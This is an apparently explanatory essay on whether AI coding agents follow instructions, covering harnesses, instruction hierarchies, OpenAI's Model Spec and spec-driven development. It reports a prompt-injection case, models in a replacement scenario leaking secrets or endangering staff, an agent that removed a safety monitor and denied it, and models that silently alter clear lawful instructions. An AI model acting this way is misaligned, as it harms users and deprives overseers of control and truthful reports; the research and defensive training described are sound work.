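# Whether AI agents reliably follow human instructions, and what intermediate specifications add

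## What it means for an agent to follow an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A person types a request, and the agent may read dozens of files, change some of them, run programs, look at the results and try again before it reports back. Most of the evidence on whether agents do what people ask comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software. These agents leave a log of each action, and anyone can run the code they produce.

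It can be hard to tell whether an agent followed its instructions, even with a full log. The instructions come from several sources at once, not only the user, and what the user said may differ from what they wanted.

### The model and its harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The software around the model supplies those abilities, and engineers call that software the harness. In a study of the source code of eleven such systems, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, put the relation as a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into seven parts: the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls,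 the coordination of helper agents, and the means of adding new abilities. (Benchmark designers also use "harness" for the software that runs a finished agent against a set of test tasks, which is a different thing.)

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop that Codex runs. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

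This output accumulates, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, so a rule the user gave early in a long session may reach the model later only in condensed form, or conceivably not at all. When an agent ignores a rule, the fault may therefore lie in the harness rather than the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes the same point about software updates. A new version of the harness can change which tools an agent has, what it sees and when it stops, while the model stays the same.

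It is less certain how much the harness matters. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test on 50 mobile-software tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor's. On 50 tasks, that sixfold difference is only about one success versus six. In the other direction, Barbaste and colleagues note that the results reported for a harness of roughly 100 lines on a standard coding benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though with different models. A thin harness is evidently enough for an agent to complete tasks, but an agent can complete a task without following every rule that came with it. Whether it follows those rules depends a good deal on what the harness includes in the model's input.

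### Where instructions come from

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, a benchmark of rule-following in coding agents, distinguish six places from which instructions reach the model:

- the harness's own default instructions, which the company behind the agent inserts at the start of every run and which users usually cannot edit;
- the system prompt, in which a developer sets the agent's role and general conduct ("never expose secrets");
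- tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to use it;
- skill descriptions, which explain when a reusable procedure applies and what rules go with it;
- instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which the maintainers of a project keep standing rules for anyone, human or machine, who works on it;
- the user's message.

Codex thus inserts several items before the message that the user thinks of as "the instruction": an account of which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any extra instructions from the user's configuration file, standing user instructions gathered from several sources, and a note on the current folder. Each item has a role, and the roles are ranked by priority: system, developer, user, then assistant. Bolin's account shows that the standing instructions and the typed message both have the user role, so the ranking cannot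 settle a conflict between them.

An instruction's authority is separate from its position in the prompt. In a small trial across nine model versions, Huang and colleagues tested conflicting rules from different places. System prompts, instruction files and user messages tended to take precedence over tool and skill descriptions, and this order did not simply follow the position of the text in the prompt. An important safety rule may therefore carry less weight if a developer puts it in a tool's description.

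To measure how well agents follow instructions, researchers break the instructions down into constraints. A constraint is a rule specific enough that a judge can look at the record of a run and mark it kept, broken or not applicable. A rule on how to name a branch (a separate line of work on the code) qualifies, but "Write good code" is too vague. Each task in *Harness-IF* gave the agent 25 to 35 constraints.

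An agent may comply with a rule without having followed it. If a rule calls for short function names and the model would have written them anyway, the rule had no effect. Where they could, Huang and colleagues reran tasks without the rule to see what the model did by default, then separately scored the rules that go against those defaults. This stricter notion of following requires the instruction to change what the agent does, and I think it is the right one for anybody who needs to rely on an agent.

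### Instruction and intent

An instruction is what someone with authority over the agent has told it to do. Intent is what that person wants, whether or not they have said it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats the two as different targets for an AI system and discusses four others: what a person's behaviour reveals about their preferences, what they would want if they were rational and informed, what is in their interest, and what is morally right. The dispute over coding agents is mostly about instruction and intent.

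Gabriel argues against designing agents only to follow instructions, because they may take the instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, and the agent circled endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race.

This worry predates AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned people to check first whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He limited this warning to machines that act too fast and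 too irrevocably for people to step in. Coding agents partly meet that condition. A user can stop one at any moment, but it may take many actions between the request and its report, and some of them, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are hard to reverse.

Aiming at the intent behind an instruction has its own difficulties. Gabriel argues that to grasp this intent, a machine may need a full model of human language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Today's language models learn much of that background from their training text, but they cannot learn from it what a particular user is trying to achieve at a given moment. Intentions can also be irrational, misinformed or harmful, so an agent that carries them out perfectly may still do damage.

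An agent can follow an instruction too literally or read too much into it. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers both errors (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

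### Removing duplicates from a list

An agent can follow even a simple instruction without doing what the user intended. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both are fair readings of the request. A language model will typically write the first version, which is probably right for most users. A user who wanted the second would get a program that runs without error but gives the wrong answer.

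Two short checks settle which was meant. Check A requires that every number in the output occur exactly once in the input. Check B requires that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appear in the output. Here is how they sort some possible outputs for [1,2,3,2,4]:

| Output | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4] | fails: 2 occurs twice in the input | passes |
| [1,3,4] | passes | passes |
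| [] | passes | fails: 1, 3 and 4 are missing |
| [4,3,1] | passes | passes |
| [1,1,3,4] | passes | passes |

Neither check is enough alone, because an empty list passes A and the unchanged input passes B. Together they rule out the reading that keeps one copy of each repeated number, as intended. But they still allow the output to be in any order and even to repeat a number, although the function is supposed to remove duplicates.

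Lahiri calls a specification, such as these checks, sound if it does not reject any correct result, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. If the user wants [1,3,4] in the original order, checks A and B are sound but incomplete. If the user wants one copy of each number, they are unsound, because they reject the right answer. The checks don't show which result the user wants, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

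### From intent to behaviour

The steps between what a person wants and what they get form a chain:

intent → request → specification → behaviour

The specification is an optional statement of the wanted result, simpler than the work itself, that somebody can review before or after the agent acts. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what the program does the "intent gap". Programmers have always had to deal with this gap, but he argues that AI widens it because models produce code faster than people can review it, and because even wrong code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests.

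The chain can fail at different points. Suppose again that the user wants [1,3,4]:

- The request was unclear. The user typed "remove duplicates", and the agent took the commoner reading and kept one copy. It broke no rule.
- The specification misstates the intent. Someone wrote down "keep one copy of each number", and the agent built exactly that.
- The agent breaks a clear rule. The specification called for repeated numbers to disappear entirely, and the agent kept one copy anyway.
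- The agent keeps the wording and misses the point. The specification was a single test, that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4], and the agent wrote a function that returns [1,3,4] whatever the input. Researchers call this specification gaming.

Experts can miss errors in a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. Automated testing revealed the omission, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

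An unclear request, a misstated specification and a broken rule can all lead to the same wrong output [1,2,3,4], but they need different fixes. A question from the agent would have cleared up the request, and a careful reader might have caught the misstatement. An automatic check would have flagged the broken rule, but the rigged function passes the only check there is.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. The CoastRunners boat looks like specification gaming, but the agent had only the score to guide it and no indication that there was a race to finish. The failure is therefore at least as much a misstatement by the people who chose the score. It is fairer to say that an agent missed the point if the request or the surrounding files showed the purpose. A language model that reads both usually has some of that information.

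There are four main views on how to make agents do what people intend. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must learn to understand people's intentions and not just interpret the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Supporters of spec-driven development want people to agree on a written specification, usually in plain language, before an agent writes any code. Lahiri and others who favour intent formalization would translate the request into specifications that a machine can check, ranging from single tests to logical contracts. Sceptics reply that a specification exact enough to settle what a program does is about as hard to get right as the program, so writing one only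 moves the difficulty from the program to the specification.

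## The case for training agents to grasp what people mean

People rarely spell out everything they want, and a good colleague doesn't need them to. Suppose a shop's programmer asks an agent for a function that removes duplicates from a list of customer numbers. If the surrounding code uses the result to send each customer one email, the function should keep one copy of each number. If the code uses it to find customers who ordered only once, the function should leave out every number that appears more than once. The request is equally vague in both cases, but an agent that reads the code can work out which is meant without a specification.

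The main reason to work on the agent rather than on the documents people give it is that an agent can use judgement in situations nobody anticipated. A specification has to be written in advance, so it covers only the situations its author thought of. An agent's judgement can also improve with each new model, without extra work from the user. If that continues, detailed specifications should matter less over time. The user would state the goal and the few facts the agent could not discover, and the agent would work out the rest, asking when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

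OpenAI similarly argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America reports that the company applied this idea to its own rulebook in an October 2026 revision, which removed most of the detailed guidance on style and left the model to adapt to what people prefer. Style is a low-risk place to start, because a user can see a wrong tone at once and ask for another.

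### OpenAI's Model Spec

An intermediate specification covers a single piece of work, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers how its models should behave in general. The overview of the 2025 version listed three aims: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's licence to operate. The version of October 29, 2026 starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

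OpenAI still limits what users can direct through what it calls the chain of command. The company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. According to Mowshowitz, only instructions in the Spec itself can have the highest level of authority, called root, while users can explicitly override user-level principles and context alone can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines.

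Within these limits, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to satisfy every plausible reading. If people might not endorse their own request on reflection, it should check with them, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. It must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

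A new subsection covers what the model may conclude from earlier conversations and memories. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of its examples, in which a user who has mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy. No one instructed it to leave this out, but anyone who understood the request would.

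Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are too easy. Several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what to do when those considerations conflict. The restaurant message arguably has this weakness, since privacy and ordinary tact both favour silence. He also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The emphasis on intent is therefore a smaller change than the new list of values suggests.

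The Spec is also an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Why aim at instructions rather than values

Training a model to follow instructions looks easier than giving it good values and letting it act on them, provided that "following" means doing what the person meant and checking when unsure.

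Developers can train an agent to grasp what people mean without first working out a complete and stable account of human values. The agent has to learn what people usually mean by what they say, which language models already do well. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because an agent that mostly does as it is told will mostly stop when told, answer questions about its plans and accept changes to its training. Its developers can therefore start with an agent that is roughly right and use its cooperation to improve it, whereas an agent that acts on slightly wrong values may treat correction as an obstacle. Developers already train for this because most customers want an AI that helps with their own projects.

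One objection is that training agents to grasp what people mean also requires teaching them human values, without acknowledging it. "Clean up this folder" is a safe request only if the agent knows that people care about the only copy of their thesis. That is true, but the agent doesn't need a full set of values. It has to predict what this user would object to, and it can ask when it is unsure. An agent that acts on its own view of what is good has to be right about far more, and people have fewer chances to correct it.

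Other problems are harder to answer:

- **Stopping.** An agent intent on its latest instruction has a reason to resist any change to that instruction, because a change would leave the task unfinished. Developers could rank its standing orders: stop when told, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task. Today's models can handle ranked goals fairly well, but this is a patch, and it might not hold in a much more capable system.
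- **Authority.** The agent must know whose instructions count, including when two managers disagree or an attacker impersonates one of them. A strong habit of obedience could also make it easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick with a prompt designed to get round its safety rules. Developers can limit access and have a second system watch for such prompts, though neither measure is likely to catch everything.
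- **Bad instructions.** A faithful agent can faithfully carry out a foolish or malicious request, and the danger grows with the number of people who control powerful agents. OpenAI's answer is to set firm boundaries that no user can remove.
- **Mixed training.** Those boundaries mean that developers train a model to refuse some instructions as well as to follow others, and they also train it to solve hard problems. These goals can pull against each other. An agent with a lasting memory might settle such conflicts in ways that its developers did not foresee.

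The worry about stopping mostly concerns systems far more capable than a coding assistant. Authority and mixed training are already practical issues, and developers have designed training methods to address them.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model fresh from its first stage of training, called pretraining, predicts how a text continues. If the text is a question, a plausible continuation may be another question. To get an assistant from this, developers add training on human examples and judgements, in roughly this order:

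1. People write good responses to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several responses to new requests, and people mark which they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, adjusts the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

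OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, from January 2022, introduced InstructGPT, a set of models trained with people in the loop. They followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 did, and were more truthful and less toxic. OpenAI made them the default for developers who used its models.

This kind of feedback rewards what raters notice. They can easily compare two short answers. After an hour of an agent's work, though, they may see a finished program and miss an unwanted change in a file nobody opened. The examples also don't show whose wishes should take priority when several people have given instructions, or what general lesson the model should draw from them.

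### Whose instructions count

Some of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The sender has included an order to forward them every email in the inbox, and the assistant obeys. Engineers call this attack a prompt injection.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models were open to injection attacks because they often gave all text the same authority. They ranked the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above text that tools return, such as web pages. Ignoring everything below the top level would protect a model from injections but make it nearly useless, so they trained it to distinguish lower-level instructions that are compatible with higher-level ones from those that conflict. For example, a car-sales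 bot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but ignore or refuse an order to sell a car for one dollar.

Compatible and conflicting instructions needed different training data. For compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top level. For conflicting instructions, they had other models write attacks and trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the attacks. In one test, the system message asked for a translation into Spanish, while the user's text contained an instruction to output only a certain command. A comparison model output the command, while the newly trained model translated the user's instruction.

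The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a similarly trained model that had not seen these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. The second result suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to resist the specific attacks in its training. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. However, the trained model also refused harmless requests more often when they resembled attacks.

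As a shortcut, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to ignore every instruction it found in a web page or a tool's output. This matters for coding agents because a user who says "set this up the way the README describes" wants the agent to follow a file that it will read through a tool. Ranking instructions by source cannot settle that case, because the file's authority depends on what the user delegated to it.

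Later methods have divided the ranking into more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the 2024 work the first training-based response to the problem. It reports that published methods still stop at three or four levels and don't scale the training penalty to the seriousness of a violation. Its own method has five levels, which is still fewer than the six sources of instructions that Huang and colleagues count for a coding agent.

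### Explaining the behaviour before showing it

The other gap in training by example is that an example can support several lessons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project at Anthropic, demonstrates this with cheese preferences. If a model learns from sample conversations to prefer cream cheese to Brie, it might be learning to favour affordable things, American things, or only certain cheeses.

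Their remedy is to add a stage, which they call midtraining, between pretraining and training on conversations that show the desired behaviour. In this stage, the model learns from many synthetic documents that discuss its specification, which describes what the developer wants it to do and why.

To test this, they wrote two specifications that justified the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by support for America. They gave each specification's documents to a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given only the documents showed these values less strongly, so the documents and the conversations both contributed.

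A more realistic test put a model in charge of a company's email. The model learned from the messages that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a specification explaining why fear of termination distorts judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They compared their method with training on conversations that included written reasoning, an approach modelled on an earlier OpenAI technique. None of the training conversations resembled the email scenario; each consisted of one request and one response.

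| Share of runs with harmful behaviour | Starting rate | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With the documents, the researchers also needed about 40 times less conversation data to reach similar results on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B they needed 60 times less, or 10 times less if the conversations included reasoning. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful behaviour without the documents. On this test, at least, the documents mainly reduced the amount of conversation data needed.

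Li and colleagues also compared rules with reasons by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules, at the same length as the second. Explanations and extra rules both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were more effective against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules; on Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% and 2%, respectively. Because the extra rules also helped, the experiment gives no reason to replace detailed specifications with judgement alone.

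A model can reach the same answer from a rule or from the rule's purpose. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the cheese and pro-America set-up and asked models to explain their choices. One model said it recommended IBM because "Rule 4" required it to take the pro-America side, while another cited the strengths of an American company. The kind of explanation a model gave depended on the motivation given for the rules during training. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the choice, but whether a model follows the rule or its purpose would matter in a case that Rule 4 didn't cover.

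All this is only indirect evidence of whether agents understand users. The email test measures whether an agent refrains from harm when it faces replacement, and an agent could pass it and still misread an instruction like "remove duplicates".

It is also unclear whether the effect survives the heavy reasoning training that leading models go through. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a negative result for a related method. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, mostly fictional scenarios in which an AI behaves well, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. The documents still affected its answers to questions similar to those in the stories. But in tests where it acted as an agent, it did no better on average than a model trained without such documents or one trained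 on stories of AIs behaving badly.

The experiment doesn't refute the Anthropic result, because its documents were stories rather than explanations of a specification, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* follows Anthropic's method more closely, using Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that training on conversations demonstrating the traits, after training on the documents, was effective at making the traits hold in unfamiliar situations. Documents about good behaviour seem to work best when training on demonstrations follows. But Li and colleagues warn that the advantage of their method may shrink as reasoning training increases.

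### Overriding a clear instruction

An agent trained to look past the wording of an instruction may do so even when the wording is exactly right. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It measured how often a model weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The rate for the two Claude models was highest in legal work, at 70.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

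A silent change is worse than an ordinary misunderstanding because a user who believes the model followed the instruction has no reason to reread the contract.

Supporters of training for intent can reply that this is the conduct the Model Spec warns against, where a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. The low rate among the other models also shows that capable systems need not behave this way. Still, OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Sol did it on 12.4% of the prompts. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. AlShikh's comparison can't show whether Anthropic's approach is to blame, because the models also differ in many other ways.

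### What the public tests leave out

If people are to rely on an agent's judgement, someone has to test it on hard cases. OpenAI publishes test prompts for its Model Spec, with markers linking individual clauses to tests. In July 2026 there were 47 prompts for the general clause on the chain of command, but none for the clause that says users may sometimes implicitly delegate authority to a tool's output, which is the README case. That month OpenAI had reported a conflict of this kind, in which a model followed a task's published instructions over the company's own.

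The same public set had no prompts for any of the four clauses on controlling and communicating side effects, or for either of the two clauses on confirming before an irreversible action. The general clause covers easier cases, where who outranks whom is clear.

OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests, so it may have tested these clauses despite the missing prompts. The count also predates the October revision. But a company deciding whether to let an agent work from a one-line request can't inspect OpenAI's internal tests, and such a request leaves the most to the agent's judgment on delegated authority, side effects and irreversible actions.

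## The case for writing a plain-language specification first

A company that can't test an agent's judgement can rely on it less by settling on a written specification before the agent starts coding. This approach is called spec-driven development, and its supporters argue for it by pointing to problems with instructing agents through chat. Yanchuleff, in *From chat to specs*, an article for Amazon's coding tool Kiro, describes an agent that starts coding before it has understood the requirements, so the developer has to keep correcting it with "actually, I meant...". Those corrections contain most of what the developer wants, but they stay in the conversation. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that teammates can't review them there and later agents can't read them. Both can read a specification kept in a file with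 the code. Changing a sentence in the specification also takes less work than undoing a program built on it.

The insurer GEICO argues in *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* that producing code is now easy, while knowing what to produce and verifying the result are still hard. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) expect developers to spend less effort on writing correct code and more on stating requirements and checking what agents produce.

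Software engineers have recommended writing specifications first for about five decades, but specifications took a lot of work to write, went out of date as the code changed, and were hard to match to the code that implemented them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the revival of the practice to a change of reader, from people to AI agents. An agent can work from ordinary prose and can draft the specification itself in minutes, which removes much of the work of writing one but doesn't obviously help with the other two problems.

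### From request to checked code

The tools differ in detail, but the full procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The developer describes the wanted result and its purpose in a few sentences.
2. The agent drafts a specification, including acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the developer will accept the result.
3. The developer reads the draft and corrects it.
4. The agent writes a technical plan, covering components, data and libraries.
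5. The agent breaks the plan into small tasks.
6. The agent writes the code, task by task.
7. The agent, the developer or both check the code against the specification and update whichever is wrong.

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, a free toolkit with one command each for the specification, the plan and the task list. Each phase produces a text file that is used in the next. Kiro also generates three files, for requirements, design and tasks. According to its documentation, users can start from the design instead when technical limits matter most, or choose a quick mode that runs all three phases without stopping for approval. Quick mode saves time, but it skips the review that is much of the reason for writing a specification first.

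Agarwal and colleagues compared the documentation of these two tools with that of OpenSpec, another popular one, and measured the specifications that each had left in well-used public projects:

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one specification covers | One change | One feature | One part of the system, with a separate file for each change |
| Human approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | Not compulsory |
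| Upkeep | The team decides | Kept current | Main file kept current, past changes archived |
| Median length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words for the main files |

The last step, checking the code against the specification, is the least settled. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a university course in which the agent reviewed the code against the requirements and coding conventions, and the teachers told students to confirm the match as well. Both checks depend on how the agent or the student interprets the prose, and Lahiri objects that a machine cannot check a prose specification directly.

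### One small feature

Suppose a shop wants to send a voucher to customers who ordered only once last month. Its programmer tells an AI agent, "Take last month's orders, remove duplicate customer numbers and export the list for the voucher mailing." The agent drafts a specification with an example in which orders from customers 17, 17, 23 and 40 produce the list 17, 23, 40.

The programmer sees customer 17 on the list, remembers that they ordered twice, and corrects the rule. In the notation of Kiro's *requirements first* guide, it now reads: WHEN a customer number appears more than once in last month's orders, THE SYSTEM SHALL leave it out of the list. The plan then names the database query and the export format. The tasks include a test that the four orders produce the list 23, 40. The agent writes the code, runs the test and checks the code against the rest of the specification. If the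 shop later asks another agent to reuse the list for a newsletter, that agent can learn from the file why the regular customers are missing.

The review succeeded because the draft contained a worked example. A draft that specified only "a list without duplicates" would have repeated the ambiguity, and the programmer would probably have approved it. But nobody in the review asked whether a cancelled order counts.

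Some tools add a second reader to find such gaps. In a demonstration of the open-source tool spec-first, a user asks for a small to-do app, and the agent first asks whether items should be kept when the page reloads. The agent then writes the specification, and a new agent with no access to the chat reviews it. The reviewer removes a drag-to-reorder step that nobody had requested and adds a rule that the app must reject an empty title. This demonstration comes from the tool's maker and illustrates the intended process, so it isn't evidence of how often the process works this way.

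### Questioning the developer until the specification is settled

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent's questions a separate stage. Its harness builds and modifies operating systems, where short requests leave out a great deal. For instance, a change to how the system allocates memory can affect how it starts new programs.

A specification agent reads the request and the relevant code, looking for missing or conflicting information. It then asks the developer about anything it could not resolve, which Zhang and colleagues call "grilling". After each answer, the agent reads the code again and may find further questions. The loop ends when the developer and agent share one interpretation of the intended behaviour, the limits of the task and the constraints the system imposes.

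The agent records the result as a specification, which describes how the affected code must behave, and a plan, which sets out the task's goals, non-goals, scope and success criteria. In one Linux example, the goal is to stop a single isolated network environment from using up a pool of labels that all such environments share. The non-goals exclude changes to the interface that other programs use, the scope names two files, and the success criteria include a limit that no unprivileged environment can exceed. Non-goals let a later reader tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten requirement. In the voucher example, the line "cancelled orders: not handled" would have shown that the omission was deliberate.

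The document also changes after coding starts. When a review agent finds a problem, a separate agent revises the plan or specification, not the code. The implementation agent then updates the code to match. Each gap found in review therefore becomes a written rule that the next agent will read.

Zhang and colleagues used the system to rebuild xv6, a small operating system for teaching. It generated 13,000 lines of code from about 8,000 lines of specification, and the result started up and passed all 70 functional tests. On 11 bug-fixing tasks in Linux, it was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex running GPT-5.5, though that is a small sample. The system also had a library of expert knowledge, a specialised reviewer and its own test environment, so the written specification may be only partly responsible for these results. A person who reviewed the whole specification would still have to read more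 than half as many lines as the code contains.

### How long a specification lasts

"Spec-driven" covers several practices that differ in what happens to the document once the code works. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, separates three:

- In spec-first work, the team writes a specification for the task at hand and may then forget it.
- In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification and continues to use it as the feature changes.
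- In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and never touch the code.

If the shop decides to include customers who ordered twice, a spec-first team might ask an agent to change only the code. A spec-anchored team would change the specification and the code together. A spec-as-source team would change one sentence of the specification and have an agent regenerate the program. Böckeler found that every approach she examined was spec-first, but that many were vague about how to maintain the specification.

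Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tried the spec-as-source idea on a coding agent. He had a language model write a 926-word specification for the agent, covering its command-line options, its handling of conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. He then asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to implement the specification in a single Python file, and it produced a working agent with no manual edits. When Monperrus gave the new agent the same specification and prompt, it also wrote a working agent. He checked both programs by hand against the specification.

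Compiler writers use a similar milestone, which a compiler reaches when it can compile its own source code. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the thing to keep and improve, because an agent can regenerate the code at any time. So reviewers should audit the specification rather than every line of the program, and an engineer can read its 926 words in under five minutes.

He also advises keeping specifications under 1,500 words and describing what the program does, without naming libraries or data structures. To find ambiguities, he suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave. This would expose a request that the two read differently. It would not have helped the shop if both had taken "remove duplicates" to have its more usual meaning, since both programs would have produced the same wrong list.

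A coding agent is a favourable case because its basic loop is simple and current models have probably read many descriptions of such loops, so the specification could leave a lot unsaid. A specification of the shop's voucher rules could not rely on this, because no model has read about them. Monperrus notes that earlier and smaller models fail at the task and that it is an open question whether the method works for much longer specifications. He points to Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM with a specification of about 34,900 words, as evidence that longer ones remain workable, though harder to verify.

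### What developers do in practice

Most accounts of spec-driven development come from people who sell or build the tools. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to learn what other developers do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made tools, and analysed 99 relevant posts and comments on Reddit. They also examined 36,890 specification files from 266 active, popular projects on GitHub. These came from a collection of 470,795 files in over 73,000 projects. Nearly all the files in that collection were first added in 2025 or later.

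Like Monperrus, most of the toolmakers said that a specification should leave out how to build the program. Most users included this anyway. A language model that judged 1,000 of the files found requirements in nearly all of them, but an estimated 77.6% also contained implementation detail, and in 58.2% that detail filled a section or more. Users sensibly added it where they expected the agent to do badly or where the agent could not know something, such as how the company's internal systems connect. But three quarters of the files with implementation detail named specifics such as functions, file paths or library versions. These change whenever programmers reorganise the code, even if the program behaves as before, so the detail that helps an agent also makes the specification go out of date sooner.

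Few people used specifications for everything. An estimated 82% of the files described new features, and interviewees commonly skipped specifications for bugs, small changes and urgent repairs. This is reasonable for any single task, but over time quick fixes change what a program does, and its specifications don't record those changes.

Users departed further from the advice when reviewing specifications. Agents drafted nearly all the interviewees' specifications, and most users read them only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read them in full typically worked where a whole team took part. On GitHub, 98.3% of the files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. Neither figure shows how many people read a file without commenting. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests,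 a single misunderstanding can spread to all three. If the shop's programmer had skimmed the draft, the agent would have tested for 17, 23, 40 and reported success.

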